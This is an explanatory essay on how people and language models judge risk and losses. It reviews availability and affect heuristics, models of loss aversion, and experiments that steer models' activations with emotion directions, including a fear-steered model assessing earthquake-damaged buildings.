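People who use Tversky and Kahneman's availability heuristic judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012), in *How Do People Judge Risks*, turned this into a precise rule. To decide which of two causes of death kills more people, a person counts the deaths from each among their family, friends and acquaintances, and chooses the cause with the higher count. In their version of the affect heuristic, the person chooses the cause that evokes more dread.

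In one study, 33 students in Basel compared 24 types of cancer, two at a time. In another, 85 students compared causes of death ranging from lightning to heart disease. The students also reported how many deaths they could recall from each cause, how much dread it evoked, and how much the government should spend to prevent one death from it. The table shows the share of answers each rule predicted correctly, among pairs for which both rules made a prediction.

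| Question | Recalled deaths | Dread |
|---|---|---|
| Which cancer kills more people? | 74.0% | 54.4% |
| Which cancer deserves more spending per death? | 60.3% | 61.9% |
| Which cause of death kills more people? | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| Which cause deserves more spending per death? | 77.6% | 75.1% |
| Which cause carries a higher risk of dying? | 78.9% | 76.6% |

Recall predicted better when students compared numbers of deaths. For the other questions, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Pachur and colleagues suggest that the spending question makes people think of an individual victim, which gives feeling more influence.

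The cancer study probably understates the role of feeling, because its dread score mostly measured beliefs about a disease. The score averaged ratings of characteristics such as whether a risk is voluntary and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. The second study also included a direct question about how much dread each cause evoked, and this simpler measure came within five percentage points of recall on the question about numbers of deaths.

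Students also could not decide by recall in about 70% of pairs or more, usually because they knew nobody who had died of either cause. They could decide by dread in most pairs. In the second study, the rule that fitted the most students (35%) used recall first and dread only when recall gave no answer. Another 32% seemed to add the two together, and only 16% were best described by one alone. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, found that another cognitive rule fitted people's answers about as well as recall did. Under that rule, people have a rough sense of how common each risk is but pull their estimates towards the average.

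### An experiment on recall and feeling

Those studies measured memories and feelings without changing either, which Efendić (2021) tried to do in *How do People Judge Risk?*. In an online experiment, Efendić asked 143 Americans to list, for each of 11 causes of death, either two or eight people they knew of who had died from it. Some of the questions came with an unpleasant picture, such as a photograph of a cancerous stomach lining.

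The median estimate of annual deaths was 30,000 when people had to think of eight victims and 25,000 when they had to think of two (p = 0.02). The median amount they would spend to prevent one death was $50,000 in the first case and $40,000 in the second (p = 0.04). The pictures had no clear effect on either answer.

However, the pictures hardly changed how people felt. On a scale from 0 (unpleasant) to 100 (pleasant), the average was 17.4 with a picture and 18.5 without one. An experiment that changes feeling by about one point cannot show that feeling matters less than memory, and Efendić acknowledges that the attempt to manipulate recall may have been more successful.

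The effect of recall is also hard to interpret. In 63% of cases, people could think of nobody, and asking for eight victims produced only about 0.15 more names per question than asking for two. The number requested may itself have raised people's estimates, since asking for eight victims suggests that the cause of death is common. If so, it should also have raised estimates among people who could think of nobody, and Efendić found no clear effect there. But the overall effect was small enough that it could easily have gone undetected in part of the data.

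People who listed more deaths felt worse, by about 2.8 points per death, and people who felt worse gave higher estimates. Efendić suggests that recall may change feeling, which then changes the judgement. This fits the view of Slovic and others that memories influence judgements partly because they carry feelings. But the estimated effect of recall through feeling is tiny. Even the top of its 95% interval corresponds to a rise of less than 2% in the estimated number of deaths, while the medians differed by 20%. The link between memories and feelings is also a correlation, and someone who has lost several relatives to cancer has many reasons to feel bad about it besides recalling their deaths in the study.

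Neither study measured perceived benefits. Availability can explain why a text about reactor accidents makes nuclear power seem less useful only if thinking of accidents makes advantages harder to recall. Researchers could test this by describing the same accidents in either distressing or clinical language, then asking people to list every accident and advantage they can think of. If the distressing version lowered benefit ratings further while the lists stayed the same, availability could not explain the difference. If ratings fell only when people listed fewer advantages, feeling would not be needed to explain the drop.

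### When a high reward signals a high risk

People also learn how risk and reward go together, and in gambling and finance the relationship is usually the opposite of the one in hazard surveys. Pleskac and Hertwig (2014), in *Ecologically Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, found that larger payoffs were less likely in all six settings they examined, including roulette, 34,443 bets on British horse races and the choice of a scientific journal. Competition explains much of this. A casino that offered large prizes at good odds would go bankrupt, and one that offered small prizes at bad odds would have no customers. Bets therefore tend to be roughly fair, which means that

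p = cost / (cost + net gain)

where p is the chance of winning. If a $2 ticket offers a $20 prize, the net gain is $18 and the chance of winning should be about 10%.

Selection can produce the same pattern. Dairy farmers choose bull semen from a catalogue that lists how profitable a bull's daughters should be and how likely the semen is to produce a pregnancy. These two measures correlated at −0.39 in one company's catalogue but at only −0.13 among all the bulls that companies choose from, presumably because companies leave out bulls that are poor on both. Finucane and colleagues assumed that societies filter technologies in a similar way.

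Pleskac and Hertwig tested whether people use such regularities by offering 138 students a gamble that cost $2 to enter. Each student saw one prize, either $2.50, $4, $10 or $20, and guessed how many of 100 marbles would win. Their estimates fell as the prize rose. If wanting a prize made it seem more likely, as some psychologists have proposed, the estimates would have risen.

The two patterns probably appear under different conditions. A student in this experiment knows the prize and the price but not the odds, and has good reason to think the gamble's designer linked the odds to both. Someone rating pesticides has no price to reason from and only a vague idea of either the risk or the benefit. The meaning of "risk" also changes, from a low chance of winning to a danger of harm. In Efendic and colleagues' replication with technologies, three of the four changes in the unmentioned attribute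 went against the rule that high rewards carry high risks.

A cognitive account could still explain those three changes if people have learned a different rule for technologies. Competent engineers tend to build cars that are both comfortable and safe, so someone who hears that a car is safe might reasonably expect it to be good in other ways. This would produce the inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit even if feeling played no part.

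*Too good to be true?* uses a method that could help test this. In two experiments, 183 people priced gambles from a set in which risk and reward were positively correlated, negatively correlated or unrelated, and later priced gambles that broke the pattern. Researchers could do the same with invented technologies, then describe only the risk of a new one and ask about its benefit. If people rely on learned rules, the direction of their answers should depend on the set they saw, but if they rely on feeling, a dangerous technology should seem less useful whichever set they saw. If feeling matters, an appealing name or picture that reveals nothing about the technology should also change ratings of both risk and benefit.

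### Does "risky" simply mean "bad"?

Efendic and colleagues caution that some people may take "risky" to mean "bad". This fits a broader account in which people have a general opinion of a technology and answer every question about it accordingly. They need not feel anything while they fill in the questionnaire.

Lennart Sjöberg, whose earlier surveys suggested that "risk" mostly means the probability of harm, has long criticised research that gives emotion a central place in risk perception. Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, disputes the standard view that people react badly to new, dreaded technologies from organisations they distrust, and calls the method behind it misleading. Sjöberg also objects to researchers using "affect" for ratings from bad to good, because such ratings measure attitudes, while the word refers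 to emotion in ordinary language and most of psychology. Sjöberg argues that emotion in this ordinary sense contributes little to perceived risk, and that the severity of the consequences matters much more.

Some of the evidence supports Sjöberg. Alhakami and Slovic's scales, such as good/bad and nice/awful, could measure either an attitude or a feeling. Sleboda and Lagerkvist found a clear inverse relationship among the people who most enjoyed thinking, which a settled opinion would explain at least as well as a quick feeling. In the second Basel study, students also rated how strongly each cause of death evoked seven basic emotions, including fear, anger and sadness. A version of the affect heuristic based on these ratings predicted their judgements poorly. But the simple dread question predicted them fairly well, and answers to it were closely related to fear and sadness.

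The finding that severity predicts perceived risk is weaker evidence against affect. In the 2026 model, dread of an accident would itself make the consequences seem more severe, so the severity ratings may already reflect dread.

Slovic and colleagues can also reply that affect, as they define it, doesn't have to be a strong emotion or even a conscious one. But if people can have the feeling without noticing it, researchers can hardly use a questionnaire to distinguish it from an opinion.

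An experiment could separate these explanations by giving people another reason for how they feel. Researchers might give everyone the same harmless drink before they rate a technology they dislike, and tell half of them that it causes slight unease. If people use their feelings as evidence, those told about the unease should blame some of it on the drink, and so rate the technology as less risky and more beneficial than the other half do. The two groups should give the same ratings if people are reporting an opinion.

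### Loss aversion from comparison

People may also judge a sum of money by comparing it with other sums they have seen. Suppose the gains in an experiment are spread evenly between 0 and 40 and the losses between 0 and 20. A loss of 10 is larger than half of the losses, while a gain of 10 is larger than only a quarter of the gains. A gain has to be 20 to rank as high as a loss of 10, so someone who judges by rank will seem to have a λ of 2. If gains and losses both ran from 0 to 20, the same person would seem to have a λ of 1. Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown showed in 2006 that such comparisons can produce the curves of prospect theory when small amounts are more common than large ones.

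Studies that vary the amounts support this idea. Lukasz Walasek and Stewart reported in 2015 moving λ from below 1 to well above 2 by changing the ranges of gains and losses. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion* lists a later set of five studies, with 2,001 people, in which gains and losses were symmetrical and appeared in random order. The researchers found no loss aversion for small amounts, but did when they repeated an earlier team's task. The mean λ in Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis may therefore partly reflect which gambles researchers offered.

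Range cannot fully explain loss aversion, because Charpentier and colleagues used the same range for gains and losses and their participants were still loss-averse. An effect of range could also involve feeling, since a loss of £10 might feel worse to someone who has mostly seen losses of £2. Researchers could test this by changing the range and having people rate their feelings as well as choose between gambles. If λ changed but the ratings did not, comparison without feeling would be the better explanation. If they changed together, feeling could be part of how comparison works.

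### Loss aversion from avoiding ruin

Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, derives something like loss aversion for a decision-maker with no feelings. The decision-maker has a stock of resources and repeatedly chooses between a small certain gain and a bet. Each unit gained or lost counts equally, and future rewards count slightly less than present ones. If the stock reaches zero, the game ends for good.

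A loss then does two kinds of damage, because it costs resources and brings ruin closer. If V(S) is the value of having a stock S, Chen measures loss sensitivity as

λ = [V(S) − V(S − loss)] / [V(S + gain) − V(S)]

When the gain and loss are equal and the stock is large, this ratio approaches 1/z, where z is the number between 0 and 1 that satisfies

b · [p · z + (1 − p) / z] = 1

Here p is the chance of winning the bet and b is how much a reward in the next round counts relative to one now. When b is 0.95 and p is 0.65, z is 0.467 and λ is 2.14, close to Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25. With the same b and p at 0.55, λ is 1.55.

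The resemblance is less impressive than it looks, because this λ has little influence on choices when the stock is large. V barely changes with S when ruin is so remote, so the decision-maker takes the option with the higher expected value. It would accept a coin toss that pays 100 or loses 50, which prospect theory predicts people will refuse. It becomes cautious only near ruin. In one of Chen's examples, a bet offers a 65% chance of gaining 24 and a 35% chance of losing 30, for an average gain of 5.1. The decision-maker prefers a certain gain of 1 when its stock is below 30, because a single loss would then end the game.

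A student who might lose €20 in a laboratory is nowhere near ruin, so the theory would apply only if people carried over habits from more dangerous situations. Chen doesn't claim that it explains human behaviour. It could also be compatible with an account based on feeling, since fear may be how people avoid ruin. One test would be a game in which players can go bankrupt, with half of them doing something calming before they choose. If the calmed players were less cautious near bankruptcy than the others but understood the rules equally well, fear would be contributing to caution. If they were just as cautious despite feeling less afraid, calculation or habit would be a more likely explanation.

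### Probability weighting from limited attention

Ignoring the odds can look like distorted probability weighting, as in the choices between drugs. Pachur, Suter and Hertwig (2017), in *How the twain can meet*, had a computer choose between gambles using simple rules and then fitted prospect theory to its choices. Pachur (2021), in *Mapping Heuristics and Prospect Theory*, summarises the curves that resulted, including these:

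| Rule | What decides the choice | Fitted curves |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | The better of the worst outcomes | Very curved weighting function, risk-averse |
| Maximax | The better of the best outcomes | Very curved weighting function, risk-seeking |
| Least-likely | The lower chance of the worst outcome | Slightly curved weighting function, very curved value function |
| Most-likely | The better of the most likely outcomes | Slightly curved weighting function, less curved value function |

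The computer had no feelings and did not misjudge any probabilities. The weighting function was most curved for the two rules that ignore probabilities, and the value function was very curved for the rule that never uses the size of an outcome to choose. A curve fitted to someone's choices may therefore measure what they pay attention to. Someone following minimax would also refuse the coin toss that pays 100 or loses 50, even if the prize were 10,000. A researcher might mistake this for extreme loss aversion.

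Pachur and colleagues acknowledge that none of these rules is a good general account of how people choose. But people may use them in some situations, and the researchers mention strong affect and time pressure as possible triggers. The affect gap may be one such case. If people stop attending to probabilities when a side effect upsets them, feeling changes the shape of the curve by changing what they attend to.

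Researchers could test whether attention matters by making people type in both probabilities before each choice. If the weighting curves for side effects and money then became similar, inattention to the probabilities would explain the original difference. If the curves remained different, people would be giving the probabilities of side effects less weight even after attending to them. Neither result would show whether feeling caused the difference.

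### Better prediction and causation

Adding a measure of feeling can improve a model's predictions even if feeling causes nothing. A resident's liking for a reactor may sum up dozens of beliefs about jobs, electricity prices, accidents and the company that runs it. A model that includes only three of those beliefs will probably predict the resident's vote better if it also includes liking, because liking stands in for the beliefs the model leaves out. Charpentier and colleagues' success in predicting gambling choices from reported feelings may have a similar explanation.

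The reverse can happen too. Suppose that feeling alone determines how risky people think a disease is, and that remembered deaths matter only because they change feeling. If a dread rating correlates with the actual feeling at 0.5 and the number of remembered deaths correlates at 0.8, the number of deaths will predict judgements better. A researcher would then wrongly conclude that memory matters and feeling doesn't. Recall may have predicted judgements better than dread among the Basel students for this reason, so that result is limited evidence against a role for feeling.

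In the replication by Efendic and colleagues, the texts changed what people knew as well as, perhaps, how they felt, so random assignment could not isolate the effect of feeling. The mediation analysis also had no measure of feeling towards the technologies. A better test would change liking without providing any information, for example by repeatedly showing the name of an unfamiliar technology next to pleasant or unpleasant pictures. Researchers would then measure how much people liked the technology, what they could recall about it and how likely they thought an accident was, before asking about its risks and benefits. If liking and both ratings changed while memories and beliefs did not, the result would be hard to explain by cognition alone. If beliefs about accidents changed as well, feeling would still be a cause, but it would affect the ratings by changing perceived probabilities,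 which the 2026 model does not allow.

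## Tests on language models

Language models are programs trained to predict text, and researchers can give them the same rating tasks and gambles they give people. Researchers can also erase a model's memory after every question or alter its internal state directly, which they cannot do with a person. When a model rates how a loss would feel, it produces the rating from patterns in human writing, so the rating is not evidence that the model feels anything.

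### Rating outcomes alone and together

Marks and Vollberg gave ten models the rating and gambling tasks that Charpentier and colleagues had given people. Nine were assistants: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.3, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5. The tenth, Llama 3.1 405B, was a base model, a text predictor without the extra training that would make it an assistant. Each assistant did the tasks 30 times, rating wins and losses of £0.20 to £12 on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy).

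When the assistants rated each outcome in a separate conversation, the exponents of their feeling functions ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. Doubling a win therefore multiplied the rating by at most 1.3, compared with 1.43 for people's expected feelings. GPT-4o mini rated almost every win close to +50, whether it was 20p or £12.

People in this task had rated gains and losses about equally strongly, but most models rated gains more strongly. The gap was widest in Gemini 3 Flash, which rated wins of £6 or more at about +50 and losses of the same size at about −26. The only exception among the assistants was Llama 3.1 70B, which rated losses more strongly below about £2 and gains more strongly above it. Training assistants to sound agreeable might inflate their ratings of gains, but the base model showed the same gap. Marks and Vollberg therefore suggest that the models may also have picked it up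 from human writing, where positive words are more common than negative ones. The evidence from the base model is preliminary because it comes from an earlier version of the prompts.

Two of the assistants, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated the outcomes with their earlier answers visible, and then rated all the outcomes together in one list. The table gives the ratings implied by Kimi's fitted curves.

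| How Kimi rated the outcomes | Win £1 | Win £10 | Lose £1 | Lose £10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each in a separate conversation | +18 | +29 | −15 | −23 |
| One at a time, with earlier answers in view | +11 | +40 | −13 | −42 |
| All in one list | +5 | +42 | −6 | −44 |

In the list, winning £10 was rated about nine times as high as winning £1, compared with 1.6 times in separate conversations. The exponents for the two models rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, making the curves almost straight, and gains were no longer rated higher than losses. The curves straightened in the same way when the outcomes were percentage changes in a share price.

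Some of this straightness may come from copying numbers rather than judging value. In 25 of its 30 runs, GPT-5 nano gave the amount as its rating, such as +12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing £12. Marks and Vollberg count these as genuine ratings, but a model that copies the amount in the question will produce a straight line whatever it has learned about feelings. The condition in which earlier answers stayed visible is better evidence that comparison matters, because the model still rated one outcome at a time and the curves still became straighter.

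That condition is also the closest to the human task, since people can remember their earlier ratings. Its exponents, from 0.34 to 0.56, are close to the human averages of 0.43 for experienced feelings and 0.51 for expected ones. But some runs produced nearly straight lines and others rated every win nearly the same, so the resemblance may come from averaging very different curves.

### From ratings to choices

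The gambling task gave estimates of λ from 0.88 to 1.59, but both extremes came from models that chose erratically. GPT-4o mini (0.88) accepted more than half of the gambles that were worth less on average than the sure amount, and none of the equations fitted Llama 4 Maverick's choices (1.59) well. The other seven estimates were between 1.03 and 1.19. With Kimi's parameters, a gain of about £5.50 offsets an even chance of losing £5, compared with about £13.70 with the 1992 parameters for people.

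Loss aversion also varies between versions of a model, so a result from one model may not hold for its successor. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four older OpenAI models with 747 people in a similar gambling task. Compared with the people, GPT-3.5 was more loss-averse, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were about the same, and GPT-4.1 was less loss-averse.

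Marks and Vollberg also tested whether a model's ratings predicted its choices better than the amounts of money did, as they had for people. They consider this test informative only when the model can see its earlier ratings as it chooses. In that condition, the amounts predicted GPT-5 nano's choices far better than its ratings did. Kimi's ratings predicted its choices better than a single prospect-theory equation for all 30 runs, but not better than an equation with separate parameters for each run. The second comparison is fairer because the ratings also differed from run to run. Kimi could also see its earlier choices and may have been repeating them. In the share-price task, which hid those choices, the ratings had no clear advantage even over the single equation (p = 0.16).

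The two models rated gains higher than losses when they rated each separately, but this gap mostly disappeared both when they compared gains and losses directly and when they made choices. Because every choice involves a comparison, the change does not show that ratings and choices draw on different values. McGraw's group had found that direct comparison makes people judge losses as more intense than gains.

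### Two ways to induce an emotion

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tried to change the emotion instead of only measuring it. They tested several models but concentrated on Qwen3-4B, a small model that can write out its reasoning before it answers.

Their first method was a prompt that told the model to pretend to be a person feeling fear, anger or another emotion. Words such as "highly" set the strength. The second method changed the model's activations, which are the lists of numbers it computes as it processes each word. The researchers used emotional and neutral texts to find a direction, v, that distinguishes fear from neutral writing. They then added it to the activations at two layers of the model:

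new activation = old activation + s · v / ‖v‖

Dividing by ‖v‖, the length of v, means that s alone sets the strength. The prompt doesn't need to mention fear.

Prompting and changing activations led to different reasoning in examples from the larger Qwen3-8B. When prompted, the model wrote that the user wanted it to act afraid, then inferred what a frightened person would choose. When its activations were changed, it wrote that it was shaking. Its text also strayed from the question and kept returning to which option was worse, so a change in its choices could come from confusion as well as from anything resembling fear.

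### What fear did to the fitted curves

| Measure in Qwen3-4B | No added emotion | Prompted fear | Fear added to activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles on gains | Closely followed expected value | Refused almost all | Accepted fewer, but still responded to expected value |
| Value exponent | About 1 | Below 1, usually a large drop | Below 1, falling gradually as s increased |
| Probability weighting | Almost a straight line | Low weight even on high chances | Less weight on small and moderate chances |
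| Loss aversion (λ) | About 1 | Impossible to estimate | Required an extra gain before accepting any loss |

The test of loss aversion used coin tosses with gains and losses of $5 to $14. The most favourable toss paid $14 or lost $5, a gain-to-loss ratio of 2.8. A model that rejects every toss could have any loss-aversion coefficient (λ) above 2.8, or it could be rejecting all gambles regardless of the stakes. The line for prompted fear on Tak and colleagues' graph is a placeholder.

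With changed activations, the model still accepted some tosses, but the change may not have been in λ. Tak and colleagues describe the change as an "entry fee". If the model required a gain $3 larger than the loss, it would risk $5 to win $8 and $10 to win $13. With a λ of 1.6 and a linear value function, it would also risk $5 to win $8, but would need a possible gain of $16 to risk $10. A fixed fee looks more like the general reluctance to gamble that Walasek and colleagues distinguish from loss aversion.

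The changes in the exponent and in probability weighting are also hard to separate. Tak and colleagues used the weighting curve

w(p) = exp[−b(−ln p)^a]

and their gambles on gains all offered a single prize or nothing. If a model is indifferent between a sure amount S and a chance p of winning G, then S^α = w(p) · G^α, which gives

S / G = exp[−(b/α)(−ln p)^a]

A higher b and a lower α have the same effect, so points of indifference determine only their ratio. For example, a model that is indifferent between a sure $40 and an even chance of $100 could have an exponent of 1 and give the chance a weight of 0.40, or have an exponent of 0.76 and give it a weight of 0.50. The randomness in the model's choices might help separate b from α, but only if the researchers have the right equation for that randomness.

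The contrast between extreme prompts and gradual changes in activations held for only some models. Prompted fear also almost entirely stopped Qwen3-8B from gambling, but in Olmo3-7B, prompting separated the value curves more cleanly than changing activations did.

### A lower threshold for calling a building unsafe

In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) added fear to the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text, while it assessed buildings after earthquakes. The model first wrote a report on the damage visible in photographs, then consulted similar cases and safety rules and labelled the building green, yellow or red (unsafe). Of the 65 buildings in the test, 37 were unsafe. Without added fear, the model labelled 10 of those 37 red and made no false alarms.

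Zhou found the fear direction by comparing the model's activations for frightening and neutral scenes, excluding pictures of disasters and damaged buildings so that the direction would not simply detect physical damage. With fear added, the model labelled 28 of the 37 unsafe buildings red, and 10 of the other 28. With fear subtracted, it labelled none red. Neither a random direction of the same size nor a happiness direction had a clear effect.

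A model can flag more unsafe buildings because its evidence has improved or because it demands less evidence. Sharper photographs, for instance, could help it find more unsafe buildings without more false alarms. If it instead started flagging every doubtful case, both would increase. Signal detection theory separates the two with these formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of unsafe buildings the model flags, F is the share of other buildings it flags, and z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means the evidence separates the two groups better. A lower c means the model flags a building on weaker evidence.

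Adding fear lowered c from 1.35 to −0.16 and d′ from 1.52 to 1.03. The middle row of the table shows what would have happened if only c had changed.

| | Unsafe buildings flagged | Other buildings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Without added fear | 27% | 0% |
| Same d′, lower c (calculated) | 82% | 27% |
| With added fear | 76% | 36% |

The model called buildings unsafe more often but became no better at telling which ones were. It may have become worse, but this is less certain because the starting value of d′, which measures that ability, depends on a standard correction. Zhou used the correction because a false-alarm rate of zero would make d′ infinite. The random direction also lowered d′ slightly more than fear did, so any loss of accuracy was probably not specific to fear.

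Affective valuation offers one explanation for a lower threshold. Let p be the probability that a building is unsafe, M the cost of missing an unsafe building and A the cost of a false alarm. Flagging the building is worthwhile when p · M is greater than (1 − p) · A, or when

p > A / (A + M)

If a miss has three times the weight of a false alarm, the threshold is 25%. If fear doubles the weight of a miss, the threshold falls to 14%, even though the evidence and the estimate of p stay the same.

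Zhou's results do not fit this explanation well, because most of the shift arose before the final decision. Adding fear only while the model wrote its damage report produced 94% of the increase in unsafe buildings flagged. The model flagged one more when fear was added only at the decision stage, with the report held fixed. Because c is calculated from the final labels, it can fall as much when the report makes every building sound worse as when the model reads the same report more cautiously.

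Fear therefore seems to have changed how the model described the evidence, which is closer to a change in beliefs than in values. But the reports described more severe damage on average whether Zhou added or subtracted the fear direction, even though the labels moved in opposite directions, so fear did not simply make the reports exaggerate the damage.

The study covers one model and a small set of buildings. Zhou also found no usable strength for sadness, because the model labeled nearly all scenes sad at every positive strength tested. The study therefore does not rule out that another unpleasant feeling would have the same effect as fear.

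### Using models to test the equations

Language models are useful for testing which influences on choice an equation can distinguish. Researchers can repeat the same gamble with and without a direction added to the model's activations, and use a random direction to check whether disruption alone changes the choices. If the fitted loss-aversion parameter, λ, rises when the only change in the model is a fixed penalty on accepting any gamble, the same method could mistake a person's general reluctance to gamble for loss aversion.

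The effects of fear on a model are much weaker evidence about people. Models learn from text in which frightened people avoid risks, and probably from psychology papers that report this, so a prompted model can act on that idea whether or not it is true. The size of the effect can also differ greatly. Fearful faces barely changed how often people gambled in Schulreich and colleagues' experiment, while prompted fear stopped Qwen3-4B from gambling almost entirely. Thirty runs of one model are also not equivalent to testing 30 people. A narrow confidence interval across those runs means only that the same model would probably answer similarly again under the same conditions.

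None of these studies tested the inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit. To test it, researchers could add a direction for liking to a language model's activations while it reads a neutral description of an invented technology. They could then ask the model about the technology's risks, its benefits and the probability of an accident in separate conversations, so that no answer could influence another.
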